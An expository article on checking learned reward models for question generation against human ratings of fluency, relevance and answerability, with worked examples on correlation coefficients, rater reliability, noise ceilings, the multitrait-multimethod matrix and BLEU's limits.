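# Checking a learned reward model against human ratings of fluency, relevance and answerability

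## Human ratings, automatic rewards and correlation coefficients

A reward model is a trained model that takes a text and returns a numerical score. Developers use this score in place of human judgement when they train a second model to write texts that score higher. Whether this improves the writing depends on how closely the scores match people's opinions of the same texts. Researchers check this by collecting human ratings and computing how well the scores agree with them. They have done this in detail for question generation.

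In question generation a document goes in and a question comes out. Some systems also take the intended answer as input. Teachers can use the output as quiz material, and researchers use it to build large datasets for question-answering systems. A generated question can be good in one respect and useless in another, so raters usually score several rating dimensions separately. Three of them matter most here:

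- **Fluency**: whether the question is grammatical and reads naturally.
- **Relevance**: whether the question concerns the document that the system wrote it for.
- **Answerability**: whether a reader can answer the question from the document alone.

In *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020) had people rate fluency from 1 to 5, relevance from 1 to 3 and answerability as 0 or 1. Definitions of these criteria vary slightly between studies. Xie and colleagues count faulty logic against fluency, for instance, while Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *QGEval*, a collection of 3,000 rated questions, give the top relevance mark only to questions about something crucial to the passage. Two studies that report a result for "relevance" may therefore have measured slightly different things.

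An example from QGEval shows why one overall mark would lose information. A system produced the question "Where did the Mongols work?" from a passage about how the Mongols moved Han Chinese artisans and farmers to Central Asia. Three raters gave the question full marks for fluency and relevance, but an average of 1.33 out of 3 for answerability. Another question, "Who was the name of Ögedei's wife?", contains a grammatical error, but its passage answers it clearly.

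The average of the raters' scores serves as the human reference. This average contains some error because raters disagree, and inter-rater reliability (how consistently independent raters score or rank the same items) limits what agreement with the reference can show.

The older method trains the generator to reproduce the one question that a person wrote for each document. But a document supports many good questions, and this training gives the generator no credit for the others. In reinforcement learning, a reward model instead scores each question the generator produces, and an update makes high-scoring questions more likely. A reward for answerability might be a question-answering system's confidence in the answer it finds in the document. This is a proxy score, an automatic score used in place of a human rating. Other rewards are learned directly from human ratings. *IntelliAsk* (2026)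 describes a reward model trained on human ratings of questions under three criteria, built because having people rate all 15,500 questions would have cost too much and tired the raters.

Human opinion influences the generator only through the reward. If the question-answering system gives high-confidence answers to questions that nobody can answer, training will produce more of those questions, and the average reward will rise. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend first testing how well a reward correlates with human judgement. They prefer this to the common practice of looking at BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human-written question.

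### Correlation and error

Suppose $n$ questions each have a human rating $h_i$ and a proxy score $s_i$. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

where the bars denote means. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks instead of values. When no two items share a rank it reduces to

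$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Kendall's $\tau$ works on pairs. A pair of questions is concordant if the human ratings and the proxy scores put the same question first, and discordant if they put different ones first. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Suppose five questions have human ratings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and proxy scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 0.7. The numerator of Pearson's formula is the sum of products, 1.50, and the denominator is $\sqrt{10 \times 0.292} \approx 1.71$, so $r = 0.88$. The proxy ranks are 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. Two of them differ from the human ranks by one, so Spearman's $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.90$. Only one of the ten pairs, the last two questions, is in the wrong order, so Kendall's $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.80$. All three coefficients come from the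 same data, so a Kendall value of 0.80 in one study is not evidence of a worse proxy than a Pearson value of 0.88 in another.

The choice of coefficient matters more when the relationship is curved or the data contain outliers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of how researchers evaluate translation metrics, compares a noisy proxy that follows a straight line overall with one that orders every item correctly along a curve. Pearson is much higher for the noisy proxy, Kendall is higher for the curved one, and Spearman falls in between. Pearson is also sensitive to outliers. Adding one extreme point to the noisy data raises it to 0.99, while Kendall is 0.82. In Pearson's favour, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) repeats the arguments that it responds to more than order and that researchers can test whether two Pearson values differ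 significantly. Pearson is also useful for checking a reward, because training typically uses the size of the score as well as its rank, and it is easy to report beside a rank coefficient.

Now add 0.3 to every proxy score in the example. All three coefficients stay exactly where they were: the mean moves with the scores, so the deviations in Pearson's formula do not change, and neither do the ranks. A correlation therefore carries no information about a constant offset. For that one needs the errors themselves, with both sets of numbers on a common scale:

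$$\text{mean error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-h_i), \qquad \text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |s_i-h_i|.$$

The human ratings become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The original proxy has a mean error of 0.04 and a mean absolute error of 0.16, so most of its errors cancel. After the shift, both figures are 0.34. Measurement researchers call a rater's constant tendency towards high or low scores "severity". It does no harm if the scores are only used to rank questions, but it does a good deal of harm if a developer keeps every question that scores above 0.6. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used language models as raters. The studies used correlations to measure concordance with clinicians and mean absolute error to measure distance from their scores.

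### Three levels of correlation

A typical test has several generators, or systems, each writing a question for each of many documents. That leaves open which items to correlate with which. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, write the options out. With $N$ systems, $M$ documents, ratings $h_{ij}$ and scores $s_{ij}$ for system $i$ on document $j$, and $c$ standing for any of the three coefficients:

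- **Pooled**: $c$ over all $N \times M$ items at once.
- **Within-document**: $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j c\big((h_{ij})_{i=1}^N, (s_{ij})_{i=1}^N\big)$, one coefficient per document, then the average.
- **System-level**: $c$ between the $N$ average ratings and the $N$ average scores.

Another variant holds the system fixed and correlates across documents. The labels vary, with pooled correlation also called "global" or "no grouping" and within-document correlation called "input level" or "group by item". The scheme is still in use, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies it to translation metrics.

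The levels can disagree completely. In this invented case four systems each write one question for two documents:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A, human rating | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Document A, proxy score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Document B, human rating | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Document B, proxy score | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Pearson's $r$ is 0.93 when pooled over all eight questions, but exactly zero within each document. The system averages (2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 against 0.45, 0.55, 0.45, 0.55) do not correlate either. The pooled agreement arises entirely because document B yields better questions than document A. Using this proxy to pick the best question for a document would therefore work no better than choosing at random.

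The pooled Pearson coefficient splits into two parts:

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{B_h B_s}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-B_h)(1-B_s)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $B_h$ and $B_s$ are the shares of the variance in ratings and in scores that lie between documents. $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the document means of ratings and scores, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between the items' deviations from those means. $r_{\text{within}}$ is close to the averaged within-document coefficient but not identical to it. When most of the variance lies between documents, the second term contributes little.

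Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, took 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each and had GPT-5 score every answer from 0 to 100. The pooled correlation with the dataset's reference scores was 0.47, but the correlation within prompts was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. By the formula above, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. Choosing the top-scored answer for each prompt gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would give.

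Landesberg measured only selection, but it follows mathematically that training depends on the same within-prompt signal. Suppose we add to the reward $r(x,y)$, for output $y$ on document $x$, any function $f(x)$ of the document alone. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) presents the proof that this changes neither the preference probabilities in the standard model nor the best achievable generator under the usual training objective with an entropy term. The probabilities stay the same because each is a ratio of exponentiated rewards, so the factor $\exp(f(x))$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A reward could therefore get a high pooled correlation from $f(x)$, by giving higher scores to documents that make for easy questions, and this would not help the generator.

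In some training methods one can watch the document's contribution drop out. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, samples several outputs for the same prompt and, as *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) sets out, converts each reward into

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\mathrm{sd}},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th output, and $m$ and $\mathrm{sd}$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards for that prompt. For document A in the table, the four proxy scores become −1, 1, −1 and 1. The update then pushes up one question that people rated 1 and one that they rated 2, with equal force. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because a spread of 0.05 that has nothing to do with quality turns into a full-sized training signal.

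The pooled figure still has some evidence in its favour. Gao and colleagues compared twelve combinations of level and coefficient on 30 sets of human ratings and 32 automatic metrics, and pooled Pearson did best both at telling metrics apart and at ranking them the same way on two halves of the data. But it beat within-document Pearson only slightly on the second test (0.774 against 0.768), and both tests measure statistical stability, not whether a correlation suits a given use. System-level correlation is suited to deciding which of several generators is better on average. It tends to be high because averaging over many documents removes much of the noise in single scores. For GPT-4 Turbo as a rater, Gao and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.92 between systems but 0.35 among the outputs of one system, so the system-level figure would be poor grounds for using those scores as a reward.

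### Ties

Raters who can only give 0 or 1 cannot rank one answerable question above another. With one rater per item, at least about half of all pairs must tie on this scale, and at least about a third on a scale of 1 to 3. Averaging helps a little, since three raters can produce four different averages on a 0/1 scale, seven on a scale of 1 to 3, and thirteen on a scale of 1 to 5. But ties are also common when most of the items are good. In the data of Gao and colleagues, the tie ratio was 0.84 for a 0/1 rating of whether a line of dialogue was understandable. For summaries, it was 0.10 for coherence and 0.53 for fluency, although both were rated from 1 to 5 by the same number of raters. The questions in QGEval average 2.99 out of 3 for relevance, so there is very little order for any proxy to reproduce.

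Kendall's coefficient has a version for tied data,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_s)}},$$

where $T_h$ counts pairs tied only in the human ratings and $T_s$ pairs tied only in the proxy scores. It gives no credit for a correctly predicted tie. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the consequence with six items rated 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One proxy scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets a single pair out of fifteen wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, inventing an order among the four equal items, and gets six pairs wrong. Their $\tau_b$ values are 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose plain pairwise accuracy instead, the share of all pairs that the proxy either orders correctly or correctly leaves tied, and this separates the two at 0.93 and 0.60. Since many proxies return long decimals and almost never tie, they add a calibration step that treats two scores as equal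 when they differ by less than a threshold fitted to the data.

Proxy scores from a language model also tie. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 distinct values and tied 67% of the pairs. If four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 all receive the same score, the choice among them is random and its expected quality is about 0.74. Asking the model directly which of two answers was better cut ties from 60% to 4% on a matched set of pairs, which means that much of the ordering lost to ties was recoverable.

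Ties do the most damage to the within-document correlation, which training depends on. If every question for a document has the same human rating, or the same proxy score, the variance is zero and the usual coefficients are undefined. Researchers commonly drop such documents from the average. Two proxies can then be averaged over different documents, and a proxy that ties on the hard documents gets a higher average as a result. Deutsch and colleagues found a case of this among translation metrics. MaTESe, which ties often, had a higher within-item $\tau_b$ than Metric-X (0.281 against 0.270), but its average covered 773 source segments while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 segments where both could be scored, Metric-X had the higher $\tau_b$, at 0.296.

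## Reliability of ratings and the matrix test taken from psychology

The coefficients above treat the average human rating as fixed, but a different small group of raters would have produced a somewhat different average. Researchers measure how much this matters with several coefficients of inter-rater reliability, which define disagreement differently.

### What counts as disagreement

Suppose two raters score four questions for answerability from 1 to 5:

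| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The two never give the same mark, but their marks always differ by the same amount, so they rank the questions identically. A constant offset does not affect Pearson's correlation, which is therefore 1.00.

Cohen's kappa counts any two different marks as a disagreement. It compares the share of identical marks, $p_o$, with the share $p_e$ that would arise if both raters handed out their own marks at random:

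$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is 0 and $p_e$ is 3/16, so kappa is −0.23. That seems harsh for raters who are always one point apart. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each pair of marks by its squared distance instead, and gives 0.71. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses an approximation that, rearranged, makes the relation to Pearson's $r$ plain:

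$$\kappa_w \approx \frac{r}{1+g}, \qquad g = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}{2\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each rater's mean and standard deviation. The penalty $g$ is zero only if the two raters have the same mean and the same spread.

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

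$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between marks for the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between marks drawn from the whole table, whatever item they belong to. The user chooses how to measure the disagreement between two marks. With squared differences, $D_o$ in the example is 1, because the raters differ by one point on every question. The eight marks form 28 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 96, so $D_e = 96/28 = 3.43$ and $\alpha = 1 - 1/3.43 = 0.71$. If any difference counts as 1 and a match as 0, $D_o$ is still 1, but $D_e$ falls to 25/28, because only three of the 28 pairs match. Alpha is then −0.12. The choice matters less when raters often give identical marks. In one of Krippendorff's own examples, with four observers and twelve items, alpha is 0.74 for unordered categories, 0.82 for ranks and 0.85 for squared differences.

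The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from real differences between items:

$$R_1 = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

with $\sigma_t^2$ the variance between items and $\sigma_e^2$ the error variance. In its one-way form the offset between raters counts as error, and the example gives 0.74. Other forms subtract each rater's mean first and give 1.00, so an intraclass correlation means little until one knows which form it is. The one-way form is closely related to alpha: *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper on software for computing alpha, rewrites an intraclass correlation in terms of squared differences and arrives at alpha's formula. The gap between 0.71 and 0.74 comes from the different ways of estimating variance from a small sample.

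Whether an offset between raters should count against reliability depends on whether the same raters score every question. If they do, a generous rater raises every average equally and the ranking of the questions stays the same. If different raters score different questions, some questions get a higher average only because a generous rater scored them, which adds noise to the reference.

Chance-corrected coefficients and the intraclass correlation all depend on how much the items vary. If two raters agree that 95 of 100 questions are answerable and disagree about the other five, their raw agreement is 95%, but alpha is −0.02 because they never agree that a question is unanswerable. When items vary this little, which is called range restriction, a low coefficient may mean that the raters are careless or that the questions are all good.

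*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be for a related statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items of a yes/no checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 210 constructed short answers against ten-item checklists. On the 180 answers it scored in full, 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts on the same answers. In simulations that held the error rate at 4.72%, widening the spread of answer quality raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Reports of reliability should therefore include the spread of the ratings.

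### An example from question generation

An early study of question generation without a given answer shows how much a published reliability figure can leave open. Wu, Jiang and Wu (2020), in *A Question Type Driven and Copy Loss Enhanced Framework*, had three annotators score 100 pairs of sentences and questions from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance and answerability. They compared their own system with a simpler baseline and with questions written by people:

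| | Fluency | Relevance | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.78 | 3.73 | 3.54 |
| New system | 4.23 | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| Written by people | 4.69 | 4.44 | 4.48 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ between annotators | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Wu and colleagues call this consistency satisfying, and the figures do show that the annotators ordered the questions in broadly similar ways on each criterion. But Spearman's coefficient compares two lists, so three annotators produce three coefficients per criterion. The paper gives one number per criterion without saying how it combines the three. An average of 0.65 could come from three pairs at 0.65 each, or from one pair at 0.95 and two at 0.50. *RECOM* (2026), which uses three language models to rate answers to Reddit questions, reports both overall and pairwise agreement. For faithfulness, alpha over all three models is 0.85, and the pairwise weighted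 kappas are 0.88, 0.82 and 0.80.

Spearman's coefficient is also unaffected by offsets, so it does not show whether one annotator was a full point stricter than the others. And because the rated questions came from different sources, the correlation would be positive even if the annotators agreed only that people write better questions than the baseline, and could not agree on which of two baseline questions was better.

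The human questions rank first on all three criteria and the baseline ranks last. The annotators may have judged three separate qualities, or they may have formed one overall impression and used it for all three ratings. Distinguishing these possibilities requires the correlations between criteria, because agreement between annotators on each criterion could be high in either case.

### How rater noise limits a correlation

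Noise in the reference lowers the correlation of every proxy with it, including a perfect one. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904. Write the human rating as $h = t + e$, where $t$ is the true score and $e$ is random error, and the proxy score as $s = u + d$ in the same way. Here the true score is the average that a very large number of raters would give. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, they contribute nothing to the covariance, so $\mathrm{Cov}(h,s) = \mathrm{Cov}(t,u)$. They do add to the variances in the denominator of Pearson's formula. With reliability defined as the true share of the variance, $R_h = \mathrm{Var}(t)/\mathrm{Var}(h)$ and $R_s = \mathrm{Var}(u)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$, it follows that

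$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_s}.$$

The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the same result and points out that more observations do not correct the lowered correlation. Rating 10,000 questions instead of 100 only gives a more precise estimate of it.

More raters per question do help. Averaging over $k$ raters divides the error variance by $k$, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

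$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}.$$

*SCRIBE* (2026), a study of brain-based representations of meaning, measured single-rater reliabilities of 0.400, 0.271 and 0.245 for its three sets of human ratings. With a single-rater reliability of 0.40, the average of three raters has a reliability of $1.2/1.8 = 0.67$. A proxy that matched the true scores exactly would correlate with this average at $\sqrt{0.67} \approx 0.82$, which is the noise ceiling. If a real proxy correlates with the average at 0.50, its estimated correlation with the true scores is $0.50/0.82 \approx 0.61$. Raising the ceiling to 0.90 would take seven raters per question.

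This calculation corrects only for noise in the human ratings. A reward model that always gives the same input the same score has no random error, and the test is meant to reveal its systematic errors. Even if a reward model's scores vary between runs, that variation should stay in the estimate, because anyone who trains on single scores will get it too.

If the published figures for Wu and colleagues' annotators are average pairwise correlations, the formulas give a three-person average a reliability of 0.81 for fluency, 0.86 for relevance and 0.85 for answerability. The ceilings on a reward's correlation with those ratings are then between 0.90 and 0.93, so unreliable ratings could not explain a correlation as low as 0.3.

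Researchers often instead use the agreement between two people as the upper limit for a proxy. Uto shows that this limit is too low, because both people's ratings are noisy, whereas a good proxy need not be. Uto also derives an intermediate figure, $\sqrt{R_1 R_k}$, for a proxy that is as noisy as one more human rater. In the example above, two people correlate at 0.40, an additional rater would correlate with the three-person average at 0.52, and the ceiling is 0.82. A proxy at 0.50 therefore does about as well as a fourth rater would.

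Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, could test this because about 80 trained raters had scored the same 140 English speeches, nearly all by learners. For fluency, a single rater had a reliability of 0.371, while the average of all the raters had a reliability of 0.979. Uto's formula predicts that one rater should correlate with the average at 0.60, and the measured value was 0.62. Uehara's automatic scorer correlated with the average at 0.82, which was higher than 81% of the individual raters but well below the ceiling of 0.99.

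### When the correction misleads

The derivation assumes that errors are random. Suppose instead that all three raters prefer long questions, whatever their quality. This shared preference raises their agreement, so it is counted as part of the true score when reliability is estimated. A proxy that also gives long questions higher scores will correlate more strongly with the ratings, and the correction then enlarges this partly spurious correlation. If the proxy's errors are correlated with those of the particular raters, for instance because it was trained on the ratings used to test it, the observed correlation can exceed the ceiling.

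Low reliability causes a different problem, because the correction divides by a small and uncertain number. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language models that judge responses to occupational tasks, split the human raters within each occupation into random halves and correlated the two sets of averages. The median correlation was 0.049, which gives a Spearman–Brown reliability of 0.093 and a ceiling of about 0.30. But the interval around that median runs from 0.010 to 0.087, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. An observed correlation of 0.15 would correct to 0.38 with the highest ceiling and to an impossible 1.07 with the lowest. I would not trust any corrected figure from such data.

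The same audit also shows that reliability depends on the level of analysis. It was 0.065 for single tasks and 0.731 for whole families of occupations. A correlation computed within documents therefore needs a reliability estimate that is also computed within documents.

Some reliability estimates are also systematically too low. Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, gives only a lower bound unless all items reflect the true score equally well. Dividing by a reliability estimate that is too low overcorrects the correlation. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem when it compared correlations between personality-type scales in people and in language models. Correcting at the level of short subscales, whose reliability estimates were too low, inflated the human correlations more than the data warranted.

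### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Even a perfectly reliable rating can measure the wrong thing. Psychologists met this problem early, in ratings of people. The psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices, and put it down to halo, the spread of one overall impression into separate ratings. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the suspicion into a test. One measures several traits by several methods and correlates everything with everything. For generated questions, the traits are the rating dimensions, and the methods are human raters and automatic rewards:

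| Correlation between | Campbell and Fiske's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same dimension, two methods | Validity diagonal | Fluency reward and human fluency |
| Different dimensions, one method | Heterotrait-monomethod | Human fluency and human relevance |
| Different dimensions, two methods | Heterotrait-heteromethod | Fluency reward and human relevance |

The reliabilities fill the remaining places, where a measure meets itself. Campbell and Fiske read the matrix by four criteria:

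1. Correlations for the same dimension by two methods should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each should be higher than the other correlations in its row and column between different dimensions measured by different methods.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations of that dimension with other dimensions measured by the same method.
4. The dimensions should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

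The comparison between different traits measured by the same method is the hardest to pass. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reprint, schoolchildren rated their peers on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but with the test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The children had apparently rated how much they liked each other, or something equally general.

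A case that is easier to misread compared peer ratings with objective measures of intelligence and effort. The two methods correlated at 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort, but rated intelligence also correlated at 0.46 with measured effort. Campbell and Fiske call single values from the validity diagonal "uninterpretable in isolation from the total matrix".

The same can happen with rewards. In this invented reward-to-human correlation matrix, each reward does its own job:

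| | Human fluency | Human relevance | Human answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency reward | **0.55** | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Relevance reward | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.30 |
| Answerability reward | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.60** |

Now keep the diagonal and change the rest:

| | Human fluency | Human relevance | Human answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency reward | **0.55** | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Relevance reward | 0.53 | **0.50** | 0.64 |
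| Answerability reward | 0.57 | 0.52 | **0.60** |

The two matrices have the same three numbers on the diagonal, so a paper that printed only the diagonal would not show how they differ. But in the second matrix, the fluency reward predicts answerability better than it predicts fluency, and the answerability reward is the best of the three at predicting fluency and the worst at predicting answerability. A developer who added these rewards together to balance the three qualities would mostly be counting one general signal three times.

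This table, like the one Xie and colleagues published for their question rewards, gives only the correlations between methods. The comparison within one method also needs the correlations among the rewards and among the human ratings. If the relevance and answerability rewards in the first matrix correlated with each other at 0.70, they would fail that comparison even though the table shows no problem.

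Rater noise can also make a good reward fail. Suppose a relevance reward has a true correlation of 0.60 with relevance and 0.50 with answerability, and the human ratings have reliabilities of 0.40 for relevance and 0.80 for answerability. The observed correlations are then 0.38 and 0.45, so the reward wrongly appears to track answerability more closely than relevance. Comparisons along a row are safe only after correcting each column for its own reliability. Comparisons down a column don't need this correction, because the same human noise lowers every entry. Marsh et al. have extended Campbell and Fiske's method to use latent correlations, which are correlations between estimated error-free scores.

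A high correlation off the diagonal can also be legitimate. A question about the wrong topic usually has no answer in the document, so relevance and answerability should correlate to some extent. The fourth criterion therefore requires the same pattern of correlations across methods, rather than correlations of zero.

### The matrix applied to metrics for generated text

*Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines these tools in a framework called MetricEval. Two of its checks measure random error. Stability is the correlation between two runs of a metric on the same outputs. Consistency, estimated with Cronbach's alpha, describes how much a system's score depends on the particular documents in the test set. The other two checks assess validity. One is the metric's correlation with a trusted criterion such as expert ratings, and the other is the matrix test, supported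 by factor analysis.

Xiao and colleagues tried it on SummEval, a dataset of 1,700 summaries by 17 systems. Three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (whether the summary is faithful to the article), fluency and relevance, and Xiao and colleagues added 16 kinds of automatic metric. Most metrics were stable, but some versions of G-Eval, which prompts a GPT model to rate a text, fell below the conventional stability threshold of 0.9. The estimates of each metric's own consistency also give a margin of error. For METEOR, a word-matching metric, the standard deviation between systems was 0.38 and the consistency was 0.966, so the standard error is $0.38\sqrt{1-0.966} \approx 0.07$. Two systems whose METEOR scores differ by less than that are hard to tell apart.

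The experts' ratings only partly passed the matrix test. Xiao and colleagues treated each expert as a method and found Kendall correlations between experts of 0.69 to 0.81 on coherence, but only 0.40 to 0.63 on fluency. Coherence and relevance ratings by the same expert correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as coherence ratings by different experts. A factor analysis, which estimates the few underlying qualities that would explain all the ratings, supported four separate qualities but put the correlation between coherence and relevance at 0.86. Because the experts barely separated these two qualities, a metric can hardly do so either. Xiao and colleagues suggest revisiting the definitions, the instructions to raters and the choice of test items.

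With that reservation, this is how G-Eval with GPT-4 compared with the experts' combined ratings:

| G-Eval score for | Expert coherence | Expert consistency | Expert fluency | Expert relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | **0.65** | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Consistency | 0.46 | **0.72** | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.65 | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.72 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 | **0.76** |

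The coherence score correlates more strongly with expert ratings of fluency and relevance than with those of coherence, and the fluency score also correlates more strongly with two other dimensions than with its own. This would not be visible from the diagonal alone, where every number looks good. Consistency and relevance have the highest value in their row and column, but relevance fails the comparison within one method because G-Eval's relevance and coherence scores correlate at 0.90. Only consistency passes every comparison, by a narrow margin of 0.72 to 0.71.

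These correlations are based on 17 systems, so they are less precise than two decimals suggest. A drop from 0.75 to 0.60 means that about ten of the 136 possible pairs of systems change order. Still, the failure is broad enough that chance probably doesn't explain all of it. SummaQA, a metric that has a question-answering model answer questions from the summary, correlated with experts' consistency ratings somewhat less than G-Eval did, but it correlated with little else. Xiao and colleagues prefer it for measuring consistency.

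The factor analysis also showed differences in leniency that were not visible in the correlations. One expert gave the top mark more readily than the other two for consistency, but less readily for coherence and relevance. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reanalyzes SummEval with a model that estimates each rater's severity separately from summary quality.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) also found mismatched dimensions when it compared a language model's scores with human ratings of interpretive answers. The model's coherence score correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of how well an answer preserved nuance, but at only 0.36 with human ratings of coherence. Its faithfulness and correctness scores both correlated at 0.90 with human coherence ratings. The p-value of 0.04 for those two correlations implies only about five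 data points, so the exact ranking could easily change with more data.

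## Question rewards before 2020 and the first test against people

Up to 2019, researchers mostly judged question generators by how closely their output matched questions written by people. Some had also begun to train generators on scores that didn't require a human-written question. The researchers who introduced these scores had not checked them against human ratings, although the scores seemed sensible.

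### Comparison with one reference question

The usual measure came from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), proposed counting the n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) that a translation shares with one or more human reference translations. A word counts at most as often as it occurs in a single reference. A translation consisting of "the" seven times therefore scores 2/7 for single words against "The cat is on the mat", and not 7/7. With $p_n$ as the share of matching n-grams,

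$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\big(1, e^{1-r/c}\big)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $c$ is the length of the translation and $r$ that of the reference. The first factor lowers the score of translations that are too short.

Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU to match human judgement only on average over a whole test set, and they preferred several references with different wording. A human translator scored 0.35 against four references but only 0.26 against two. Question generation met neither condition, because a reward has to score questions one at a time and the standard datasets had only one reference question for each passage and answer.

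The same question can also be worded in very different ways. *Putting the Horse Before the Cart* (Kumar, Ramakrishnan and Li, 2018) gives the pair "who is the widow of ray croc?" and "ray croc was married to whom?". If the first is the reference, the second shares two of its six words and one of its five word pairs with it, but no run of three words, so the product in the BLEU formula is zero and the BLEU score is too.

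A good question may even ask about a different fact from the reference question. *Addressing Semantic Drift in Question Generation for Semi-Supervised Question Answering* (Zhang and Bansal, 2019) contains a passage in which a student paper began publication in 1987 and a rival paper began to show a conservative bias in the same year. The reference asks about the first event, so a question about the second scores 15 out of 100, even though the answer to both is 1987. By contrast, in an example from *Evaluating BERT-based Rewards for Question Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and Hauff, 2021), "The treaty of versailles was subject to the treaty of versailles?" scores 53 because it repeats long stretches of its reference.

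Kumar and colleagues used BLEU as a reward. Their generator scored 14.5 on BLEU, against 12.7 for their earlier system, but three judges found only 41.5% of its questions relevant, against 48% for the earlier system. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain the drop. In a cleaner comparison, they added rewards for overlap with the source sentence and for getting the expected answer from a question-answering system. The share of relevant questions rose to 78%, but BLEU barely reflected this improvement, rising only to 15.0.

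### Correlations for word-overlap metrics

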